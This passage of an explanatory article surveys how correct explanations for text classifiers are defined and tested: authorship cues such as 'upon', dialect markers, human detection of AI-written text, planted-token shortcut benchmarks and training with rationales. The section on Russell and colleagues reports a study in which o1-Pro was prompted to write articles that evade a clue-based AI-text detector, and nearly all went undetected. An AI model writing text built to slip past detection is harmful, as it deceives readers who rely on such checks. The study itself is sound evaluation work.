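| 3 | 0.089 | 0.004 | Hamilton, 20 to 1 |

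An annotator who knew that "upon" was typical of Hamilton would highlight it wherever it occurred. But a single "upon" in 2,000 words is evidence for Madison, because Hamilton would have used it more often. Which author the word points to depends on how many times it occurs and how long the text is, and highlighting the word shows neither. The annotator would also need to know both men's usual rates, which they could not learn from reading one essay.

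### When the evidence is an absence

The evidence for Madison is strongest when "upon" doesn't occur at all, and then there is nothing to highlight. This evidence is stronger in longer papers. If the word is missing from a 1,000-word paper, the odds favour Madison by 17 to 1, and if it is missing from a 3,000-word paper, by about 4,900 to 1. Mosteller and Wallace's simpler analysis used only rates, so it treated these two cases alike, which they list as a weakness.

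The figure of 289 to 1 assumes that Hamilton always used "upon" at the same underlying rate. Mosteller and Wallace also fitted a negative binomial distribution, which lets the rate vary between pieces of writing. Its probability of a zero count is (1 + λ/κ)^(−κ), where a smaller κ means more variation, and they estimated κ at 4.20 for Hamilton's "upon" from blocks of about 200 words. If whole papers varied as much as these blocks did, Hamilton would leave the word out of a 2,000-word paper about 2.4% of the time, and the odds for Madison would fall to about 30 to 1, which is still strong evidence.

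Many attribution methods, like human annotators, can't mark a missing word as evidence. LIME works by deleting words, so it can't test the effect of a word that isn't in the text. A simple classifier might start with a score that leans towards Madison and move it towards Hamilton each time "upon" occurs. For a paper without the word, it would predict Madison, and the contribution of "upon" to that prediction would be zero.

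A free-text rationale can say that something is missing, such as "this paper never uses 'upon', and Hamilton would have used it about six times." A written reason for labeling a comment "no attack" does the same, but any reader can see that a comment contains no insult. To write the sentence about "upon", somebody must first have counted the word in papers whose author is known.

### When many weak cues add up

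Most words separate Hamilton and Madison much less clearly than "upon" does. Mosteller and Wallace give the rates of three common words in 48 papers by Hamilton and 50 by Madison, including some from outside the Federalist.

| Rate per 1,000 words | Hamilton's papers | Madison's papers | Ratio in favour of Madison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "by" at 11 or more | 5 of 48 | 30 of 50 | 5.8 |
| "to" below 35 | 8 of 48 | 27 of 50 | 3.2 |
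| "from" below 9 | 48 of 48 | 45 of 50 | 0.9 |

None of these three properties would be convincing alone, but if the three rates varied independently, a paper with all three properties would be about 17 times as likely to come from Madison (5.8 × 3.2 × 0.9). Mosteller and Wallace note that word rates are not quite independent, so they used papers of known authorship to calibrate their weighted total. They listed 165 candidate words, and according to Time magazine, the comparison that combined the evidence with Bayes' theorem used 30.

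A rationale for the result would have to list 30 rates with a weight for each. People can read such a list, but they couldn't produce or check it by reading the essays.

Human readers do sometimes find a good marker. The historian Douglass Adair told one of the two statisticians that Hamilton wrote "while" where Madison wrote "whilst", and this encouraged them to start the project. An annotator could highlight "whilst" and give a sensible reason. But such words are rare, and many of the papers contain neither "while" nor "whilst".

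Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed papers. Most later studies agree, but Rudman argued in 2012 that many of the twelve, and perhaps all, were collaborations. If he is right, neither "Madison" nor "Hamilton" is the correct label for those papers, and a rationale for "Madison" would explain the wrong label.

### Historical texts: ranking the features and removing them

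Letter sequences are even harder to interpret. In *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications*, Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to decide whether two ten-sentence passages of medieval Latin prose had the same author. The passages came from five authors, including Dante and Boccaccio. The classifier compared how often each of 1,000 sequences of two or three letters occurred in the two passages, and it was right about 84% of the time.

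The classifier gives each sequence a weight, so the features are easy to rank by importance. "Ae" had by far the largest weight. If one passage used it much more than the other, the classifier was more likely to answer "different authors". Setzu and colleagues suggest that this is because medieval scholars were beginning to write "e" where classical Latin had "ae", and each author presumably had a preference. A philologist can judge whether this makes sense once someone points it out. The expert is then explaining a feature that the computer has already found, which reverses the usual order of collecting rationales.

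To test the ranking, Setzu and colleagues removed features one at a time, starting with the largest weight, and measured performance after each removal. They repeated this with ten random orders. The classifier became useless after very few removals in the ranked order, much sooner than in the random orders. They take this as proof that the ranking is informative.

The loss of accuracy is good evidence that the classifier relied on the removed sequences, but not that the others carry little information about authorship. The researchers didn't retrain the classifier between removals. Its score starts at 2.29 in favour of "same author", and the largest weights all push it towards "different authors", so without them the classifier will probably answer "same author" for nearly every pair. If retrained, it might have recovered much of its accuracy from the remaining sequences.

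The ranking also explained individual decisions poorly. Setzu and colleagues took the features with the five highest and five lowest weights and showed what each contributed to four randomly chosen pairs. Many of the features didn't occur in any of the four. Those that did occur contributed a lot to some pairs and little to others, regardless of the correct label. The researchers conclude that a short list of features risks giving a scholar an incomplete "and thus wrong" picture. They recommend a tool for exploring the whole feature set, but the scholar would then have a thousand letter sequences to consider.

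Scholars do give reasons for attributing a text to someone, but those reasons differ from the evidence a classifier uses. According to Setzu and colleagues, an expert might ask whether the supposed author could have known the events described, or whether the opinions fit what that author believed. A gold rationale based on such knowledge from outside the document could be excellent scholarship and still have no overlap with the evidence available to a classifier that only counts letters.

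### Dialects: checking features against earlier findings

Linguists have recorded for generations which words people use where, so researchers studying regional language have a reference other than annotators' intuitions. In *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, Roemling, Scherrer and Miletić (2024) used these records to check a classifier that predicts where a German social media post was written. Police sometimes ask forensic linguists the same question about ransom notes and threats, and the linguists usually work by hand.

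The posts came from Jodel, an anonymous app that records each user's location. Roemling and colleagues trained classifiers on 200,000 posts per region and then deleted one word at a time from correctly classified posts. A word's impact score was the fall in the classifier's score for the predicted region, which amounts to the comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale. They kept the five highest-scoring words in each post and discarded any word kept for only one post or for more than one region. They then averaged each remaining word's scores and examined the 100 words with the highest averages for each region.

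Many of these words were good regional markers. The Swiss list included "isch" (Swiss German for "is"), and the Austrian list included "Matura", the Austrian school-leaving exam. Several forms of "gucken" ("to look") pointed to northern Germany, which matches an atlas of German dialects that records the verb in the centre and north. The atlas is independent of the classifier, so this agreement is stronger evidence than an annotator's opinion that the word sounds northern.

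Other words were less convincing. On average, 14% of the top words were place names or similar local references, which may help locate an author without being evidence of dialect. The Swiss list also contained ordinary French words, because people in western Switzerland post in French. According to the researchers who collected the posts, two slang terms on the south-western German list are more typical of Jodel than of any region. "Ritter" ("knight") appeared for the south-east, but Roemling and colleagues offer no reason for it. An unexplained word could be a discovery or a chance pattern in the data, and there is no way to tell which from the atlas.

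The procedure also favours evidence that people can recognise. It discards every word that explained more than one region, which removes words such as "upon" that people use everywhere but at different rates. It deletes only words that are present, so it misses evidence from the absence of a word. Its lists therefore look more like human rationales than the classifier's full evidence probably would.

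Reasons also became harder to find as the classes became more alike. The German-language model got 75% of posts right when it chose between Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Accuracy fell to 58% when the researchers divided Germany in two and to 48% when they divided it in three, although guessing would have got only 25% and 20% right. For the regions within Germany, many of the top words were ordinary standard German, such as "Vorname" ("first name"). Some of the errors may come from wrong labels, because the app records where people are, not where they learned to speak.

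### When people are confident and wrong

Annotators who don't know the evidence usually give plausible reasons rather than leave the rationale blank. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) examined how people judge whether a person or a machine wrote a self-description, such as a profile. Participants treated first-person pronouns and words about family as signs of a human author, but these were equally common in both kinds of text. A system that used such words more often could produce text that people considered "more human than human".

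A dataset of rationales from these participants would look normal. Different annotators might well make the same mistake and mark the same pronouns, which would produce high agreement. The usual check on rationale quality is whether several people mark the same words, so it can't detect a mistake they share.

Results from four freelancers in a later study were similar. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked them to label 60 articles, half of them by journalists and half by OpenAI's GPT-4o. These four never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing. They recognised 57% of the machine-written articles but also accused about 52% of the human-written ones, which is close to guessing. Their average confidence was nevertheless 4.03 out of 5. (People are also close to chance at recognising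 deceptive reviews.)

Their written explanations show what went wrong. They took any unusual or "fancy" word as a sign that a machine wrote the text, but language models overuse particular words, such as "testament" and "crucial". They expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but professional writers make more small errors than GPT-4o does. They also attributed neutral prose to machines, which is a poor rule for newspaper articles.

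### Whether the task or the annotator sets the limit

Some people can see evidence in a text that others miss, and Russell and colleagues found that changing the annotators made a very large difference. One person in their first group, who edited machine-written text every day, got almost everything right. The researchers recruited four more people with similar experience, and these five "experts" recognised 93% of GPT-4o's articles on average while misclassifying only about 4% of the human-written ones. The experts received no training or feedback on their answers.

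The five then labelled four more batches of 60 articles, including articles by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased articles by GPT-4o, and articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro with and without instructions to avoid detection. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong on one. People can therefore learn to see the evidence in this task. The first annotators lacked the experience to see it, but their results alone would have suggested that the task was impossible.

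The experts also gave reasons. Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations into categories, and an explanation could fall into several.

| Kind of clue | Share of explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Words that models overuse |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Examples always listed in threes |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No small errors |
| Originality | 23.7% | No surprises or humour |
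| Quotations | 22.3% | Every source speaks in the same way |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation |

An annotator can highlight an overused word, but a lack of humour has no location in the text, and the sameness of the quotations is only apparent when someone reads them together. So even the experts' reasons include rates and absences, which written comments capture better than highlights do.

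People who label texts accurately may still give incomplete reasons. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, but only one of the five experts mentioned such names. Another relied heavily on words typical of OpenAI's models and did worse on Claude, identifying 80% of its articles and mislabeling 30% of the human ones as AI-generated. The majority vote is so accurate partly because the experts noticed different things. Keeping only the reasons that most of them gave, as dataset builders often do, would discard what only one expert noticed.

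The reasons also go out of date. One expert recognised all of Claude's articles but only 17% of o1-Pro's, and none of those written to avoid detection. This expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both. All the models in the study date from 2024 and have since been replaced. The word "crucial" may have been good evidence of AI writing then but not now, so a gold rationale for this class needs a date and the name of a model. The study had only five experts, who read only American non-fiction articles.

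The experts seem to know more than they managed to write down. Russell and colleagues paid each of them for a list of clues and combined the lists into a guidebook. GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, recognised 17% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles without the guidebook and 87% with it. The clues therefore helped, although GPT-4o's false positive rate across all five batches also rose from 2% to 11%. The researchers then gave o1-Pro the guidebook and told it to write articles that would evade a detector using those clues. GPT-4o with the guidebook caught 1 of these 30 articles, while the experts' majority vote caught all 30. The experts may have used clues they had never listed, or they may have recognised the listed ones in forms that GPT-4o missed.

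### Marked passages in machine-written text

Russell and colleagues had their annotators highlight passages and write comments, but Creo and Ranganath (2026) report that the dataset contains no marked passages. Their paper, *Show, Don't TELL*, is a follow-up that trains a detector to point out its evidence. Creo and Ranganath know of no dataset that has both marked passages and written explanations for human and machine-written text.

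They therefore had language models make one. For up to 2,000 examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared a human text with an AI-edited version, and marked and explained the passages in each that distinguished them. For another 316, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 marked the passages that an annotator's comment from the earlier study seemed to refer to. These 316 have some connection to human reasons, but a model matched each reason to the text.

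The examples were meant to teach the detector, TELL, only how to format its answers. After this stage, it separated machine-written text from human text poorly, with an AUC of 0.638. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance. Further training that rewarded correct labels raised the AUC to 0.927. Creo and Ranganath also compared TELL's explanations with human annotations on criteria such as concreteness, coherence and plausibility, and TELL's won 72.3% of the time on average.

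An explanation can do well on those criteria and still cite a feature that doesn't separate the classes. In one of Creo and Ranganath's examples, TELL marks a contradiction in a passage that says a system uses two servers, then describes one machine as the server and the other as the client. A reader can confirm the contradiction, but someone would have to count contradictions in human-written and machine-written texts to find out whether they are more common in the latter.

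### What training and expert correction can add

The success of frequent users suggests that training could make ordinary annotators good ones. Russell and colleagues expect this too, since each expert could at least learn the clues that the others had noticed. Creo and Ranganath propose TELL as a teaching tool. But neither study trained people and then tested them, and the experts had long practice rather than training. Annotators who learn a list of clues might become more accurate, or they might only become more uniform, all marking "crucial" because it is on the list.

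Expert time is also expensive. Russell and colleagues spent about $4,900 on labels and explanations for 300 articles. A cheaper approach is to have a language model draft the explanations and an expert correct a small sample. *ICLEF* (Saakyan and Muresan, 2023) did this for informal writing. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 listed the informal features of each sentence and quoted the evidence for them, as in "textese ('asap')". An expert with a master's degree in linguistics then checked 50 sentences in two or three hours and found critical errors in about 56% of the explanations of informality. For example, GPT-3.5 had called "I would" abbreviated language.

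Saakyan and Muresan put 35 of the corrections into a prompt and had GPT-3.5 look for similar errors in the rest of the data. It changed 2,853 explanations, about 30%. When experts reviewed 100 examples, they accepted 87% of the explanations of informality. The researchers let the model only delete features because they worried that it would add new mistakes. The method therefore makes the explanations more accurate but can't add evidence that the first draft missed, so they are not exhaustive rationales.

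They also tested whether the explanations contained information about authorship. They trained a small model, Alpaca, on the corrected data and had it list the informal features in pairs of texts by the same author or by different authors. They scored the similarity of two texts by the intersection-over-union of their features. For example, if one text contained colloquialisms and textese and the other contained colloquialisms and abbreviations, they shared one of three features, so their similarity was 1/3. The AUCs below show how well this score separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs, where 50 is chance.

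| Source of the explanations | AUC |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, trained on the corrected data | 56.4 |
| Vicuna, shown ten examples | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5, shown ten examples | 47.0 |

An AUC of 56.4 is only a little better than chance. Saakyan and Muresan call the test preliminary, and it used only the names of the features, not their frequencies. The test also can't show that the expert's corrections caused the gain. Alpaca was trained on thousands of examples, while the other two models were given ten, and the paper reports no authorship result for a model trained on the uncorrected explanations.

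Expert correction works best where people can recognise a bad reason even if they would struggle to write a complete one. A linguist can see from a single sentence that "I would" is not an abbreviation, but would have to count "upon" in texts whose author is already known before deciding whether it is a good reason for labelling a text "Hamilton".

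## The case for building the correct explanation into the data

A researcher who writes the rule that assigns the labels knows from the start what the evidence for each label is, and can test whether an attribution method finds it. Mosteller and Wallace, by contrast, had to count "upon" in dozens of papers before they knew what it was evidence of. DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists checking attributions against a known rule in its catalogue of evaluation measures as a test of faithfulness and not just plausibility. DFKI states that this assumes a classifier that predicts the labels accurately must do so for the intended reason.

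### Documents stitched together from different classes

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, objected that human annotators miss cues such as the surname "Kolstad". Like "Posting", this word won't be marked by an annotator but will probably be learned by a classifier, because 11 of its 13 occurrences in the newsgroup collection are in posts about electronics.

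Poerner and colleagues' alternative needs no annotators. They trained classifiers on ordinary documents, then split the test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time. The classifier labels each combined document, and the attribution method picks the word it rates most important for that label. The method scores a hit if the word comes from a document of the predicted class. For example, if the label is "Middle East politics", the top word should come from a sentence posted in that group, not one about cars. They discarded combined documents in which no sentence came from the predicted class, which removed 14% to 20% of the newsgroup documents and almost none of the Yelp ones.

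They also ran a grammar test, in which a network reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. The correct word for an explanation to pick is the verb's subject. The table gives the lowest and highest share of hits across the networks tested (five for the stitched documents, four for grammar).

| Method | Yelp reviews (2 classes) | Newsgroups (20 classes) | Grammar |
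|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.62–0.67 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.85–0.94 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.85–0.91 |
| LRP | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Gradient norm | 0.61–0.70 | 0.25–0.79 | 0.19–0.63 |
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE, the researchers' own variant of LIME, samples runs of up to six consecutive words instead of deleting words at random. LRP and DeepLIFT pass the class score back through the network layer by layer and divide it among the words. The gradient norm measures how much the output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. It ignores the direction of the change, so a word that counts heavily against "positive" scores as high as one that counts equally heavily for it. This probably explains why the gradient norm did no better than picking a random word on Yelp.

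LIMSSE did best overall on the stitched documents, but on grammar it was about as good as always choosing the last word before the verb, which scores 0.66 or 0.67. LIMSSE samples six words at a time, so it can't connect a verb to a subject further away than that.

The reference answer in the stitched test is also sometimes wrong. A positive review may contain a negative sentence and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. Poerner and colleagues concede that this makes the absolute scores unreliable, but they consider the comparisons between methods valid. The comparisons are valid only if the errors lower all methods' scores equally, and they may lower those of faithful methods most. Suppose a stitched document contains "Kolstad" in a sentence from another newsgroup, plus an uninformative sentence from the electronics group. If the classifier answers "electronics" because of the name,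 a method that correctly reports this gets no hit.

### A planted word that decides the label

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, reduced this risk by planting the evidence themselves and checking that the classifier used it. In the simplest version, the procedure is:

1. Take a real dataset, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and invent two tokens, "#0" and "#1", that occur nowhere in it.
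2. Copy some of the reviews, insert one of the tokens at a random position in each, and set the label to match the token, whatever the review says.
3. Train one classifier on the original data plus these copies, which make the dataset 20% larger, and another on the original data alone.
4. Test both classifiers on new reviews that all contain a planted token.
5. If the first classifier is almost always right and the second is at chance, apply the attribution methods to the first and see whether they rank the planted token highest.

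Two harder versions use a pair of tokens. In the "token in context" version, "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if a third token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, "#0" and "#1" both occur, and whichever comes first decides the label. Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens from these pairs into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a single token wouldn't show that an example was artificial.

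The fourth step addresses the objection that a classifier may ignore the planted cue. Across three datasets and three kinds of cue, classifiers trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the planted texts correctly, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data. Averaged over the three cues, accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Results were very similar on test texts whose planted label always contradicted the original one, so that the rest of the text pointed to the wrong answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, describes the protocol as an important complement to human rationales.

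The table shows results for full-length film reviews. The score is the share of planted tokens that the method ranked first (for a single token) or in the top two (for a pair). The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
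| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the word, which keeps the direction of the word's effect. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank text to the real one.

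The gradient norm, which did so badly on the stitched documents, is the best method here for BERT, but for the LSTM it finds only about half of the planted tokens when there are two. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that skip layers. A ranking of methods for one type of classifier is a poor guide to their ranking for another. All four methods easily find a single planted token in the LSTM but miss many of the pairs.

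Small settings matter as much as the choice of method. A gradient has hundreds of components for each word, which researchers have to reduce to one score. On BERT, gradient scores found 87% to 100% of the planted tokens when researchers took the norm of the components, but 34% to 46% when they averaged them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) had reported that attribution methods found a single planted word only 12% or 13% of the time, and Bastings and colleagues blame this on averaging. LIME's score on the ordered pairs in BERT rose from 0.44 to 0.70 when it used 1,000 altered copies of each review instead of 100. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

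### Question answering turned into classification

Planted tokens don't resemble real language. *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard et al., 2020) avoids them by using a task in which the definition of the label determines the correct rationale. Its data come from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of Wikipedia passages paired with questions, some of which the passages don't answer. The classifier has to decide whether the passage contains the answer. For example, one passage describes how a Norman army invaded Dyrrachium in 1185, and one question asks when the Normans attacked the city. The label is "answerable", and the correct rationale is the sentence with the date.

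Rychener and colleagues use the whole sentence because the answer alone wouldn't justify the label. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", a reader who doesn't already know the answer needs the words "the capital of France is" as well as "Paris" to see that the passage answers it. Attribution methods that score words therefore need their scores combined into one per sentence, either the sum or the highest. The benchmark uses only passages that contain the answer and that the classifier labelled correctly, because there is no correct sentence for the others.

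The table gives the percentage of passages in which each method ranked the correct sentence first, scoring each sentence by the sum of its word scores. One model had learned to judge directly whether a question was answerable, and the other had learned to find answers.

| Method | Answerability model | Answer-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 74.7 | 91.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 66.7 | 85.9 |
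| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 61.0 | 91.3 |
| LIME, 100 altered copies | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| SHAP, 100 altered copies | 54.9 | 65.9 |
| Random | 24.6 | 25.4 |

SHAP is similar to LIME but weights the altered copies using a formula from game theory. Rychener and colleagues conclude that researchers should use gradients if they have access to the model's internals. But they didn't have the resources to run LIME with its default of 5,000 copies. Since LIME improved so much between 100 and 1,000 copies in the planted-word tests, the gap they measured between gradients and LIME is probably too wide.

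A second score reverses the order. It is meant to reward methods that separate the correct sentence clearly from the rest:

SNR = (score of the correct sentence − mean score of the others)² / variance of the others' scores

On the answerability model, LIME reached an SNR of 126 when each sentence's score was the highest of its word scores. The gradient reached 37, about the same as random scores. Rychener and colleagues treat SNR as secondary, partly because a method could raise it by making the scores of the sentences it rates unimportant more uniform. The formula also squares the difference between the correct sentence's score and the others, so a method that scored the correct sentence far *below* the others would get a high SNR.

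They checked the reference by deleting the answer sentence and, separately, by deleting everything else. The answerability model's probability fell by an average of 0.62 without the answer sentence and by only 0.03 without the rest, which they take as confirmation that the sentence is both necessary and sufficient. The 0.03 fall supports sufficiency, but the 0.62 fall is less convincing evidence of necessity. They note that this model's probability either stays the same or changes by a full 1, so an average fall of 0.62 means that the model still predicted "answerable" for roughly 38% of the passages after the answer sentence was deleted. For those passages, it may have been relying on something else, such as names that the passage shares with the question. If so, an attribution method that correctly pointed to those names would have been penalized.

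### Defining correctness before measuring it

The three tests use different definitions of a correct explanation: a word from the right document, a token that decides the label, or the sentence with the answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that the whole field has this problem. Researchers usually design an algorithm and then look for uses for it. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, never defines which features LIME should highlight, so the algorithm's output becomes the definition of importance and can't be wrong.

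Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start by asking what users need to know, turn this into a formal requirement, and only then design and test methods. One example they offer is the "statistical association property", which requires any feature that a method gives non-zero importance to be statistically associated with the true label. They consider the property necessary for most uses of explanations, though not sufficient.

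Many popular methods fail it, and a two-feature example is enough to show why. Let *z* be the class signal, which is +1 or −1, and let *d* be noise unrelated to the class. The classifier sees two features:

x1 = z + d

x2 = d

Subtracting the second feature from the first removes the noise, because x1 − x2 = (z + d) − d = z. This rule is perfect, and it gives the features weights of +1 and −1.

| Text | z | d | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
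|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C | +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| D | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Texts A and B have the same x2 but belong to different classes, and so do C and D. x2 alone gives no information about the class, yet its weight is as large as that of x1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that give suppressors non-zero importance. Removal metrics don't expose the error, because removing x2 does make the classifier worse.

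Suppressors are easy to imagine in text. The length of a Federalist paper presumably says little about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote it, but a classifier that counts "upon" needs the length to turn the count into a rate. An attribution method might then report length as important, and a historian might wrongly conclude that one of them wrote longer papers. In a higher-stakes example from Haufe and colleagues, a hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the effect of sex from some other feature.

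Whether an explanation of how the model works should say that it uses x2 depends on what "use" means. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's true importance as the model's output minus its output after someone alters that feature. Setting x2 to zero in text A changes the output from 1 to 4, so x2 has an importance of 1 − 4 = −3. But if the noise *d* itself changes, x1 and x2 change together and the output stays at 1, so x2 has an importance of 0. No experiment can settle which kind of alteration is correct until someone says what the explanation is for.

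The association property would also rule out some explanations that the builders of text benchmarks consider correct. In the ordered-pair test, both planted tokens are present whichever label is right, so neither token's presence indicates the label. Bastings and colleagues count both as the correct explanation, whereas a method that satisfied the property for the presence of single words would have to give both a score of zero. The property is useful for finding words that indicate a class, but a developer looking for a rule the model has learned needs to see both tokens.

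Haufe and colleagues support benchmarks with the correct explanations built in, including a gender-balanced text dataset by Wilming and colleagues for measuring errors and bias in explanations. But they warn that no benchmark can cover every real situation. A benchmark can show that a method fails, but a good score doesn't prove that the method works elsewhere.

### Whether the results carry over to real classifiers

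Planted cues are simpler than most real ones. "#0" is a new token with no other meaning, and it always indicates the right label. Bastings and colleagues defend short lexical cues as realistic because classifiers trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and make little use of the rest of the review. They add that highlighting is unsuitable for more abstract rules, since a reader would struggle to spot even a simple grammatical rule in a dozen highlighted words.

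This is a fair defence of the test as a way of finding crude shortcuts, but it does not cover classes that people can't explain, where the evidence is how often words occur or their absence. None of the three constructions includes such evidence, although a researcher could label artificial texts by a word's frequency. Scores already fall when the cue grows from one token to two, so good results on planted words are weak evidence that a method would work when a class depends on the frequencies of thirty words.

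In her University of Washington thesis, *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) tested whether the choice of test set changes which explanation method looks best. She compared two gradient methods on three language models with 7 billion parameters each. These models predict the next word rather than classify texts, but the question is the same. The first test set consisted of artificial sentences from a grammar benchmark, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", where "niece" determines the verb form. The second contained more natural sentences, written by the models themselves, with the same kind of grammatical evidence. In the third, the models named the main character of a book, and the evidence was the book's title.

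The scores below measure how much of the preceding text someone must read, in the method's order of importance, before reaching the first piece of true evidence. Lower scores are better.

| Model and test set | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, artificial grammar | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2, natural grammar | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2, book characters | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
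| Mistral, artificial grammar | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, natural grammar | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Mistral, book characters | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

For these two models, the gradient norm is the better method on both grammar sets but the worse one on the book characters, where neither method beats a random order. For the third model, OLMo, neither method is clearly better than random on any set. Serrano concludes that unnatural sentences do little harm, but that the test should use the same kind of evidence users will look for. For Llama 2, whether the sentences are natural matters more than this conclusion suggests, because the gap between the methods almost disappears on the natural ones.

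The change on the book characters may have a second cause, because the kind of question changed along with the kind of evidence. In the grammar tests, Serrano had the methods explain why the model preferred one verb form to the other. In the book test, they explained the name on its own, without an alternative. She ruled out one other explanation, the greater length of the book sentences, by analysing the shorter and longer halves separately.

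Newer benchmarks don't necessarily test the kind of evidence used in text classification either. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) released a set of real sentences with the correct evidence marked, but the task is again subject-verb agreement. The 2026 framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues covers images, tables and time series, not text. A grammar benchmark could mislead a developer choosing a method for a topic classifier, just as the stitched documents would have misled anyone who used them to choose LIMSSE for a grammar task.

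## Judging explanations by how much they improve a trained model

A planted feature gives researchers the correct explanation only for the data they planted it in. For ordinary texts, they can instead test whether explanations help a model learn the task. A label marks a film review as negative. A rationale also identifies "not a great movie" as the reason, rather than the director's name in the same review. If the rationales are right, a model trained with them should classify better than one trained on the same reviews with labels alone.

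The argument is strongest when labelled texts are scarce. With ten essays by Hamilton and ten by Madison, many words will differ in frequency by chance, and the labels alone don't show which differences will recur in other essays. A hint to look only at function words would rule out many of the chance differences. Researchers could test the hint by training a classifier with and without it, even if nobody could write the correct explanation for a single essay.

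At equal data, the measure is:

training gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

The model trained with explanations and the model trained without them learn from the same labelled texts, and both are tested on predicting the true labels of new texts. This comparison ignores the time spent annotating explanations. A comparison at equal annotation time gives the model without explanations more labelled texts. As a hypothetical example, if 20 hours of marking rationales raised accuracy from 80% to 83%, but 20 hours of extra labelling would have raised it to 85%, marking rationales would give a 3-point gain at equal data but a 2-point loss at equal time.

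### How explanations enter training

Most methods add a penalty to the quantity that the model minimises during training:

total loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss

The rationale loss grows as the model's word scores move away from the human marks, and λ sets how much this loss counts in training. Attention regularisation applies the penalty to the model's attention weights. If a person marks "hate" in "I hate this movie", the softmax function turns the marks 0, 1, 0, 0 into target weights of about 0.17, 0.48, 0.17 and 0.17. A model that puts 0.25 of its attention on each word differs from these targets by an average of 0.11 per word, and training shifts its attention towards "hate".

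The same formula directs attention to marked tokens much more weakly in long texts. The film reviews in one recent experiment average 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked. In a review of that size, the marked tokens get about 16% of the target attention, so the model is trained to put the other 84% on unmarked tokens.

Explanation regularisation is the general form, in which the word scores can come from attention or another attribution method, such as gradient × input. Both kinds of penalty use rationales only during training, so the trained classifier needs only the text. Researchers usually append free-text rationales to the input instead, often at test time as well, which changes what the comparison measures.

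### Gains on unfamiliar data

In *ER-TEST* (2022), Joshi, Chan and colleagues trained a model on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, using the rationales that Carton and colleagues had derived from the treebank's phrase ratings. They tested it on other sentences from the same dataset and on three sets of reviews not used in training. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

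| Training | Same dataset | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Gradient × input, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Attention, KL divergence | 94.3 | 91.4 | 94.6 | 96.7 |
| Gradient × input, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 |

The absolute error and the KL divergence compare the model's scores with the marks word by word. The order loss requires only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one.

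Rationales made almost no difference on the same dataset, where the model already got 94% right from labels alone. On the long film reviews, two of the methods gained 6 to 7 points. This fits the idea that rationales keep a model from relying on quirks of one dataset, which do no harm until the data change. But the labels-only model's results on the long reviews varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points across three runs, so one bad run may account for part of the gain.

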